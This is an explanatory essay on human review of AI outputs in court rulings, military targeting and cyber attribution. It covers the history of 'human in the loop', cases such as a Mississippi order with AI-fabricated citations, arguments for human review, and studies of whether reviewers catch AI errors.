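# Human review of AI in court rulings, national defence and cyber attribution

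## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

"Human in the loop" means that an AI output has no effect until a person approves it. The phrase appears in laws, military policy and company guidelines, usually as a safeguard in which a qualified person checks the software's proposal and decides. Judges and their clerks now use AI to draft rulings, armed forces use it to pick out possible targets, and governments and security companies use it to work out who carried out a cyberattack (cyber attribution). A wrong output in any of these fields can do serious harm, and the usual safeguard is to require a person's approval.

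People also use "human in the loop" much more loosely. Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that computer scientists apply it both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. These two people have very different power over what happens next. Some of the confusion comes from the term's history.

### From fire control to AI policy

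The loop was originally a control loop, a circuit in which a device measures its own result, compares it with a goal and corrects the difference. An operator tracking a target for a missile system was one part of such a circuit. For *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) searched archives and found the earliest use of the exact phrase in a 1958 US Naval Research Laboratory report, though they think engineers were probably saying it by the mid-1940s. Early writers treated human adaptability as a nuisance. Birmingham and Taylor observed in 1954 that operators adjust their behaviour to compensate for a bad design, which makes them hard to describe in an equation. They wanted the operator's task to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier", and machines to replace the operator wherever feasible. They considered monitoring a system for safety a separate job.

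By 1988 the term also covered simulations in which people act in real time, and by 1993 it covered people who train an algorithm. It later entered policy. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that sorted weapons by whether a human must command each use of force, can override it, or has no part in it. An expert group advising the European Commission used similar terms in its 2019 AI ethics guidelines. A 2024 White House framework bars agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

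*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the idea of a human in the loop as a merger of several traditions. In its account, the user who must prevent accidental harm comes from aviation, the person who authorises consequential actions comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and the person whose feedback trains the model comes from machine learning. Fire-control engineers tried to design around people's adaptable judgement, which is now the main reason for including a person.

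### The path from output to effect

An AI output that affects someone can pass through five stages: the model produces it, a reviewer examines it, someone with authority decides, an institution acts, and those affected may appeal or seek a correction. A court order from Mississippi went through most of these stages.

In July 2025 a law clerk to the federal judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, a generative AI tool, while drafting an order that temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and universities. In a letter to the office that administers the federal courts, Wingate (2025) wrote that the clerk had used the tool to synthesise public information from the case file. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, but this early draft skipped them and entered the public record as the court's order. The decision stage still took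 place, at least formally, because Wingate signed the order on 20 July, as Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*.

Correcting the order took much longer than producing it. The state's lawyers pointed out errors within two days. Robinson (2026) recounts in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties and cited sworn statements from four people who appear nowhere in the record. The court issued a corrected version, which still cited a case that does not exist. On 22 October 2026, fifteen months after the first order, a federal appeals court threw out the injunction that Wingate had since entered and sent the case to a different judge. The account of how the errors arose is Wingate's own, and the appeals court relied on it.

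At different points on this path, a person can choose the tool and write its instructions, check the draft, sign it, halt the action once it has begun, or hear the appeal. A reviewer who catches an invented case before the ruling is signed prevents the harm, whereas an appeals court can only repair it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats oversight of a running system as potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still intervene before the output takes effect.

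### In, on and out of the loop

Baum and Laux distinguish between a human *in*, *on* and *out of* the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system doesn't act until the person approves. For example, a car changes lanes only after the driver confirms. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A car might choose its own route unless the driver objects. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can step in before the effect, as when a car brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react.

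Approval and veto can look similar on a screen, but they differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is called away from the desk, a program that requires approval waits, while one that allows a short time to object goes ahead once that time runs out. By this measure, the European expert group's 2019 definition is rather odd, because it counts a person as "in" the loop if they are merely able to intervene in every decision cycle. Baum and Laux would describe that person as "on" the loop.

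Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which process is being described. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives the example of adaptive cruise control. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop. If it is keeping a set speed and distance, the driver only monitors and is on the loop, even though the car is the same. Partly for this reason, DiNapoli wants the Defense Department to stop using the phrase "human in the loop" for AI. He also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for how much the person must contribute.

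Under Baum and Laux's definitions, a mandatory sign-off counts as in the loop however routine it has become, so a person can be in the loop and contribute almost nothing. They intend this, because their categories describe causes and leave quality to a separate judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each decision the strongest and slowest form of control, but says it degrades into rubber-stamping when volume rises. It adds a position *over* the loop, for people who set objectives and review overall performance. They can supervise many more decisions but notice harm to any one individual late.

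### What the reviewer does, or fails to do

Most systems in courts, targeting and attribution provide *decision support*, in which AI informs or recommends and a person formally decides. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used one such tool to rate suspects' risk of reoffending, and officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. The EDPS reports that in practice officers frequently followed the score. It recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when operators rely heavily on its advice.

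*Verification* means checking an AI output against evidence that does not come from the AI. After the Mississippi order, Wingate had his staff print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the copies to the final draft. Asking the same chatbot whether its citations are real would not qualify. An *override* is a reviewer's decision to reject or change an output. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) presents Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, as a human in the loop. In 1983 he reported a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm.

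Two kinds of error make the reviewer's work harder. A *hallucination* is a fluent but false AI output, such as a citation to a nonexistent case. The corrected Mississippi order, for example, cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, whose name looks like that of any other school case. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a radiologist may adopt the software's wrong reading of a scan they would have read correctly without it.

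*Nominal review* is approval by a person who lacks the time, information, skill or authority to reject the output. A clerk who gets ten seconds per file and cannot see the underlying documents performs nominal review. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), explains that under European data protection guidelines an organisation cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by fabricating human involvement, for instance by having staff routinely apply computer-generated profiles without any real influence on the result. According to *Humanwashing* (2026), developers have an incentive to claim human involvement and leave the details vague when a rule exempts systems in which a human plays a role.

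### A ruling, a target and an attacker

The Mississippi order is the case for the courts, and the most prominent recent case for national defence is the American strike on Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which also relays a Bloomberg report that Maven, the US military's AI-enabled targeting software, had recommended the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an openly partisan newsletter article, summarises the same Bloomberg investigation and says that officials involved in an internal review listed outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI for work that used to take analysts hours. The Pentagon has not published the review, so the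 part that AI played remains unsettled. Outside lawyers face the same limit, so Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, had to assess the strike's legality from the available evidence.

In cyber attribution, suppose malware shuts down a hospital network, and an AI tool compares the code with earlier attacks and attributes it to a group working for a foreign government. An analyst would want to know whether someone else could have copied or planted the matching code, a deception known as a false flag, and would rate confidence in the conclusion as low, moderate or high. Officials would then decide whether to publicly accuse that government, impose sanctions or retaliate.

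| | Draft ruling | Proposed target | Named attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the expert? | The judge, with law clerks | Intelligence analysts and military lawyers; a commander decides | Threat analysts; government officials decide on a response |
| How long does a check take? | Minutes per citation, hours or days for a whole draft | Often hours by hand; combat may allow far less | Days to months, depending on access to victims' systems and intelligence |
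| Can a mistake be undone? | Usually, by correction or appeal, though the ruling has effect meanwhile | No, once people are dead | Partly: a government can withdraw an accusation or lift sanctions, but cannot take back a counterattack |
| Can outsiders see the evidence? | Mostly: filings and cited cases are generally public | Rarely: target files are secret | In part: companies may publish technical traces, while agencies protect their sources |

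The courts do best on nearly every row. The state's lawyers in Mississippi needed only two days because they could compare the order with the case file and the text of the statute. Nobody outside the US military has a comparable file for Minab. Even in Mississippi, outside scrutiny depended on some luck. Wingate had removed the original order from public view, and the appeals judges could read it because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

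### Three duties that rules often merge

A requirement for a human in the loop can impose three different duties. Someone must *decide*, which takes the authority to say no. Someone must *verify*, which takes time, skill and access to independent evidence. Someone must *answer* for the result by explaining it afterwards and bearing the consequences if it was wrong.

One person may hold all three, but often several people share them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) stresses that oversight consists of roles, which need not correspond to individual people. In its hospital example, a radiologist overrides a single faulty output, while a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups. Militaries also divide the work. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three to six people behind a typical drone strike in the war in Ukraine, including a pilot, an operator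 who watches the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to engage. In Wingate's chambers, a second law clerk now reviews every draft before the judge sees it. The judge's letter still describes the accuracy of cited cases as "my job", so the judge remains answerable for what the clerk checks.

Government guidance tends to combine these duties. State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) treats human review as complete once a responsible person has confirmed that the facts are right, that the output suits its purpose, and that they will personally vouch for it. For many uses, the state accepts an existing approval, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, as sufficient. This takes little effort and may be adequate for low-risk office work. But while a signature establishes who approved a document and who is accountable for it, it is weak evidence that anyone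 compared the document with its sources. Oregon also allows reviewers to check only a sample of repetitive work, which leaves someone accountable for many items that no one has verified.

A person can fill one of these roles while another goes unfilled. In Mississippi, a judge made the decision and later had to answer for it, losing the case but receiving no sanction, but nobody had verified the draft. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, whatever its members found, the EDPS notes. The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final call on Minab. Even if he is right, it is not known whether anyone checked the recommendation against current imagery. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) urge regulators to work out which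 role they want a person to play before they require one.

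## Why should a person have to check what an AI concludes?

Supporters of human review usually give one of four reasons: people catch mistakes that machines make, someone has to answer for the result, some decisions about a human being should come from another human being, and human delay can stop a crisis from escalating. The reason behind a rule matters because a reviewer who is there to catch mistakes needs different powers from one who is there to take responsibility.

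The reason for requiring human review also affects how long the requirement will make sense. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) cites the International Committee of the Red Cross's distinction between objections about the limits of the technology, which better technology could answer, and objections that would apply even to a machine that worked perfectly. The same distinction is useful for courts and cyber attribution.

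### People catch mistakes that machines make

The most familiar argument for human review is that it reduces errors. AI systems make mistakes, a qualified person with the right information can recognise some of them, and someone with authority over the output can correct them before they cause harm. Review should therefore leave fewer harmful errors than the AI would produce alone.

Michigan's unemployment agency provides some support for this. Its fraud-detection system, MIDAS, flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, and garnished the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply, all without staff involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found 93% of the system's fraud findings to be wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The comparison is rough because the cases that people reviewed may have been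 different to begin with, and a 44% error rate is still terrible. After a class-action lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding.

One argument is that people understand context better than machines do. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the example of telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, which requires a soldier to understand the other person's intentions. Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, makes a similar case in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos does not think that more data or computing power will enable a machine to judge which.

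But Ramos's experience also shows how people fail. In August 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks an AI system that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision.

Law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) argues in *Chief Justice Robots* that courts should judge an AI by the quality of its output, whatever process produced it, and compare it with ordinary human performance instead of perfection. He proposes a test named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average performers complete the same tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing which are the program's. Under this test, a program that does at least as well as the average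 performer is good enough to replace a person.

Volokh judges legal reasoning by how persuasive it is. An AI that can write winning briefs could write the best argument for each possible result in a case and then choose the most persuasive. If judges kept adopting its draft opinions, he would eventually "promote" it and let it decide cases. He expects such a judge to be cheaper and quicker, which would help people who cannot afford long litigation, and he considers hacking and exploitable glitches the more serious obstacles. In 2019 this was a thought experiment about software that might never exist, but judges now use AI to write drafts, as in the first steps he described.

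Persuasion is a risky test, however, when nobody checks the underlying facts. The Mississippi order was convincing enough for a judge to sign, even though it named plaintiffs who had never joined the case. Volokh does say that fact-finding needs a different test. Legal conclusions are also hard to check, because there is often no agreed answer to compare them with. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* notes that some commentators consider law too indeterminate for anyone to show that a machine is more accurate than a judge. The article disagrees and proposes three ways to show it, which it calls the consensus, comparison and process paths. A proposed target is easier to check, at least afterwards, because whether the building was a school is a question of fact.

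A reviewer can also be less accurate than the AI and still be useful, provided the two make different mistakes. The reviewer must remove more errors than they introduce, and experiments are needed to test whether they do. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors left to remove, and each mistaken override does more harm. Preventing errors therefore becomes a weaker reason for human review, and at some point it could even become a reason to remove the reviewer.

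### Someone has to answer for the result

When a ruling or an attack wrongs someone, the victim can reasonably expect a person to explain it and accept the consequences. Software cannot do this. On this view, a person must approve what the AI proposes so that somebody is answerable for it.

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gives the best-known version of the argument as it applies to war. Sparrow starts from the premise that combatants can fight justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths they cause. Otherwise, he argues, they treat their enemies like vermin and leave grieving relatives not knowing who killed their family members or why.

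Sparrow then imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and considers three candidates for the blame:

- The programmers may have warned buyers about the risk, and could neither predict nor control what a system would do after learning from experience.
- The commanding officer accepted some risk by deploying the aircraft, as an officer does when firing artillery, but the aircraft chose its own target.
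- The machine cannot be responsible because punishment only makes sense for something that can suffer.

Since none of them can fairly take the blame, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had named this kind of problem a *responsibility gap* in 2004.

Sparrow accepts that requiring a person to approve each attack would close the gap in responsibility for a while. But he points out that a fighter pilot may depend on software that interprets radar data and labels other aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame for acting on it. The same problem arises with all decision support, including when a judge reads an AI summary of the evidence or an analyst receives an AI match between two pieces of malware.

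Several philosophers deny that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Sparrow had compared these weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are not fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison to argue that whoever deploys a nearly autonomous weapon is responsible for what it does. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is plainly responsible for killings by the children his forces abducted and armed. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) bases the commander's responsibility on the choice to activate the weapon. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machine does.

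Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may be nobody's fault. Engineers build a bridge to a required level of reliability, and if a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, there may be no one to blame. Simpson and Müller think the same could be true of a weapon that fails outside its required tolerance, so they hold governments responsible for setting and enforcing that standard.

It is fairly easy to find someone to take the blame, but harder to ensure that this person had any control over what happened. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility can fall on a human operator who had little influence over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a *moral crumple zone*, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or managed it.

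Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and an auxiliary tank gave misleading information. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. Elish agrees that the operators made mistakes but argues that this account left out the control room's design and the managers who had ignored earlier trouble with the filters.

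Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and another ship, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer steering control by accident. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version of the system.

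Even if an AI is rarely wrong, someone must answer for its errors, because each one harms somebody. But this need for accountability justifies human review only if the reviewer has the power, information, judgement and time that Crootof and colleagues list as conditions for fair responsibility. If the reviewer lacks these, approval is nominal review, and the institution has mainly chosen in advance whom to blame.

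### A human being's claim to a human decision-maker

Some people would object to a machine judge or an autonomous weapon even if it never made a mistake and someone always answered for it. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) bases this view on the laws of war. He argues that they require combatants to deliberate about the lives an attack may take, as well as to reach an acceptable result, and that only a responsible human can fulfil that duty. A commander can therefore delegate it only to another responsible human. On this argument, a machine can never have the authority to initiate lethal force, however well it performs.

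Asaro illustrates the deliberation he means with Red Cross guidance on when civilians lose their protection from attack. They lose it only if their act is likely to cause enough harm, would cause it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Someone who injures a soldier in self-defence against unlawful violence does not meet the last condition, so a soldier may have to work out why a person acted. Asaro also holds that a human decision is only a minimum and that nominal review would not fulfil the duty.

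He extends the argument to courts. Due process, as he understands it, includes the right to question a rule and whether it fits the case, and to appeal to another person's understanding. His 2012 claim that no known algorithm could draw on contradictory legal perspectives now seems outdated, since language models readily argue both sides of a case, but his principle does not depend on it.

Lawyers have since developed this idea into a proposed *right to a human judge*. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an independent and impartial tribunal but does not specify that its members must be human. Farooqui, in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("the right to be judged by a human"), argues that the drafters assumed in 1950 that judges would be human, and that states should now make the requirement explicit. Among the supporting arguments he reviews, Marcin Górski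 doubts that an algorithmic court could be independent, because it lacks a conscience and remains a tool of the people who programmed it, while Zou and Lefley rely on dignity and the value of being heard by a person. The UN special rapporteur on judicial independence, Margaret Satterthwaite, has also said that the right to an independent tribunal requires access to a human judge. European courts have not yet had to decide the question.

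These proposals differ in how much they would let AI do. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe said in 2021 that judges should not delegate any part of a decision to an AI tool. Farooqui's proposal would let human officers "superintend" a final decision, which could include approving a draft that an AI wrote. A litigant would then have a human judge in name, but might not get the hearing that Zou and Lefley value.

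In war, the obvious reply is that existing weapons, such as artillery shells, do not recognise anyone's humanity either. *Robots and Respect* (2016) concludes that the supposed moral difference between autonomous and accepted weapons is illusory. Sparrow, who had defended the difference, concedes part of this in his own paper, *Robots and respect*. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, he writes, the charge of disrespect depends on a convention about what respect requires. Conventions can still matter. Desecrating a grave is an insult even though societies honour their dead in different ways. *Crimes of Dispassion* defends the dignity argument differently, arguing that autonomous killing also dehumanises the people who use it and erodes their moral restraint as it becomes routine.

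Volokh replies that people need sound opinions from a judge, and that a method nobody recognises as human reasoning can still produce them. Kieffaber (2026) also challenges textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a law as written. He imagines a country where "Judge.AI" tells citizens in advance exactly how it would rule on anything they plan to do. He thinks a consistent textualist has to accept this system because it is perfectly predictable. Someone who has waited years for a hearing might also feel more respected by a fast, predictable machine than by an overworked judge.

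Two arguments for human judges apply even if the AI makes no mistakes. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a perfect prediction of a good judge's decision would come from correlations between features such as syntax patterns in legal texts, which he considers the wrong basis for a ruling. The second concerns equality. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, endorses the democratic principle that anyone who dispenses justice should also be subject to the laws they apply. Unlike a judge, a program cannot be sued or arrested under the same law as the defendant.

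The dignity argument seems stronger for courts than for war. A defendant can speak to the judge and hear reasons, while a soldier under attack usually has no contact with whoever approved the attack. Public opinion supports the argument only weakly. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate as AI involvement increased, but the source of the data affected their views far more.

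The argument has limits even in war. Crootof and colleagues note that an incoming missile has no claim to a human decision before an air-defence system shoots it down. The argument also does not apply to most cyber attribution, at least until a finding about malware leads a government to punish a particular person. Where it applies, it holds however good the technology becomes. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends the argument to campaigners for this reason, and because a campaign that stresses only civilian safety implies that machines may freely kill soldiers.

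### Delay as a safeguard

People decide more slowly than automated systems, which can be an advantage. Automated systems can respond to each other before any political leader understands what is happening. If their responses are hostile, two countries could enter or escalate a conflict that neither government chose. Requiring a person to approve each step gives leaders time to look for a mistake or decide that the matter is not worth a war.

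Asaro compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9%, in the Dow Jones index. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could slow such trading by requiring a person to approve each transaction, a role they call *friction*. The crash shows that automated systems can accelerate one another, but it is only an analogy for war. A timer could also impose a delay, so a reviewer adds something only if they use the time to seek new information or reconsider, as Petrov did when he doubted the missile warning in 1983.

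A serious military objection to human review is that a slower force may lose. Sparrow sets out the reasoning, although he opposes the weapons it is used to justify. Faster missiles and better sensors keep shortening the time available to respond, especially in air combat, and eventually a person will take too long to decide. An enemy can also jam the communication link to a human overseer or attack it first. A force that needs human approval would then be at a substantial disadvantage against one that does not, so once one country removes the requirement, all the others have a strong incentive to follow.

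*Meaningful human command* (2023) responds by moving the deliberation earlier. It proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on a medical precedent, in which commanders decide before deployment what a system may do. They would first work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials until they understood how it behaves. This would help with accountability, since the commander makes an informed choice and answers for it. But it gives up the pause at the moment of action, which is the point of the argument from restraint.

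Treaties offer another way out of the race. Asaro notes that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions made these weapons harder to produce profitably and costlier to use, although the bans did not eliminate them. Simpson and Müller defend autonomous weapons in principle, but they also cite the landmine treaty as evidence that states can agree to give up a useful weapon.

The objection that human review is too slow applies to only some decisions. It is convincing for a ship with seconds to stop a missile. It has little force for a planned strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow, and almost none for a government deciding how to respond to a cyberattack, since attribution usually takes days or months anyway. Better AI would help by reducing false alarms, but two accurate systems could still escalate a conflict if each correctly detected the other's preparations and responded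 at once.

### Matching the reviewer's powers to the reason

Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles for a human in the loop. Besides correcting errors, answering for results, protecting dignity and adding friction, a person may take over when a system breaks down, give reasons for its decisions, or help users deal with it. Some people are there only to show that someone has acted on the risks, or to keep their jobs. The powers a person needs depend on the role. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs none, but someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, and someone who explains a decision must understand how the system reached it, even if they cannot change it.

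| Reason for review | What the reviewer needs | If the AI becomes more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Expertise, independent evidence and power to change the output | Weakens, and may eventually favour removing the reviewer |
| Answering for the result | Real control, with enough information and time to use it | Remains, because rare errors still have victims |
| Legitimacy and dignity | Freedom to consider the individual case and reach their own decision | Remains, because it never depended on accuracy |
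| Restraint | Power to withhold or postpone action | Weakens partly, because accurate systems can still escalate |

These aims can conflict. Crootof and colleagues suggest that even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than judges do, dignity and the need for reasons might justify keeping a judge at the centre of sentencing. A legislature that accepts lower accuracy for these reasons should say so, because otherwise a later study showing that judges reduce accuracy would seem to settle whether they should keep that role.

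Crootof and colleagues also warn that professionals often defend their jobs by claiming to correct errors. Doctors, lawyers and fighter pilots have an interest in keeping people involved. So does the European bar council, since a right to a human judge would help protect its members' work, though this does not make its argument wrong. Where lawmakers would rather not specify the reviewer's role, Crootof and colleagues suggest requiring companies to do so, with lighter oversight for those that justify their answer and fines for those that refuse. They suspect that few designers would admit they want a reviewer there to take the blame.

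## Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Human reviewers catch some AI errors, miss others, and sometimes replace a correct output with a wrong one. Whether review reduces errors overall depends on how often each happens and how often the AI was wrong. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers know the right answer to each case and can plant mistakes. Judges, commanders and threat analysts work under different conditions, so the medical figures are only a rough guide to what they would catch.

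### When review reduces errors

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a building is a military site, and is wrong 10% of the time. A reviewer catches 60% of its errors but wrongly overturns 5% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong and 900 are correct. The reviewer fixes 60 of the wrong answers and wrongly overturns 45 of the correct ones. The 40 missed errors and 45 new ones total 85, so review cuts the error rate from 10% to 8.5%.

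If the same reviewer checks 1,000 answers from a better AI that is wrong only 2% of the time, the reviewer fixes 12 of the 20 errors but wrongly changes 49 of the 980 correct answers. That leaves 57 errors, or 5.7%, nearly three times as many as the AI made alone.

In general, if the AI errs at rate e, the reviewer catches a share d of the errors, and the reviewer wrongly overturns a share f of the correct outputs, then:

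final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term counts the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer adds. Review helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, which means that ed must be larger than (1 − e)f. Setting the two equal and solving for e gives the break-even point:

e = f / (d + f)

For this reviewer, that is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%.

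| AI's error rate | Error rate after review (d = 60%, f = 5%) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12% |
| 10% | 8.5% |
| 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2% | 5.7% |
| 0% | 5% |

However good the AI becomes, the final error rate never falls below the 5% at which this reviewer spoils correct answers.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. A commander might consider striking a school far worse than calling off a legitimate strike. With the 2% AI, review prevents 12 errors and adds 49, so it is still worthwhile if each error it prevents would do more than about four times the harm of each one it adds. The formula also assumes that overturning a wrong answer produces the right one. This holds for yes-or-no questions, but a judge who strikes out one bad citation may replace it with another.

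The share d is the reviewer's success rate on the cases that the AI gets wrong, which can be much lower than their overall success rate. If a reviewer who is right 80% of the time when working alone makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's, they will find the right answer in 80% of the cases the AI gets wrong. If the same blurred images or misleading documents mislead both of them, the figure might be only 40%. With f still at 5%, that lower figure raises the break-even point from 5.9% to 11.1%.

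Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found such overlap across ten datasets on tasks that included diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. They took cases where one person disagreed with the AI and compared the answer of a second person who had not seen the AI's. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but disagreed with it in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong, slightly less often than a coin toss would have.

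Using more AI models as reviewers has the same problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was worth about two independent votes after researchers accounted for shared errors.

### People and AI together, compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest earlier survey of the evidence. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how people, an AI, and the two together performed on the same task. It used Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

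The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all the AI's answers. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement.

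Losses also appeared mainly in tasks where people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27), which resemble approving or rejecting a target. In open-ended tasks, which are closer to drafting a ruling, the average effect was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

These experiments mostly predate the use of language models at work, but later results look similar. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The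 radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as evidence independent of their own assessments, although the two overlapped.

The gap may grow as AI improves. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers complete work tasks, most of them with one of 13 language models. On analysis and writing tasks, the weaker models alone earned grades of about 3.3 to 3.7 out of 7, and people raised this to about 4.3. The strongest models alone earned 5 to 6, but people lowered this to about 4.3. The participants had no formal duty to review the model's output, but they had the final say over what they submitted.

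### Professionals checking language models

Researchers plant errors in AI advice to see what happens when the AI is wrong, which comparisons of average performance do not show. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice; the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group chose to consult the AI.

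In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. However, the paper's figures imply that the AI alone was right on about 88% of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the citations.

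When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the AI's sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the sources were supportive, so the study cannot show that the citations caused the difference. The result still gives courts some reason for concern, because legal drafts persuade largely by citing authorities.

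People also miss errors in human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a trial in which 221 peer reviewers at a medical journal found, on average, two of the eight weaknesses that researchers inserted into a manuscript. In another trial, 68% of 203 reviewers failed to notice that a paper's results did not support its conclusions. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers have to show people the same error under different labels.

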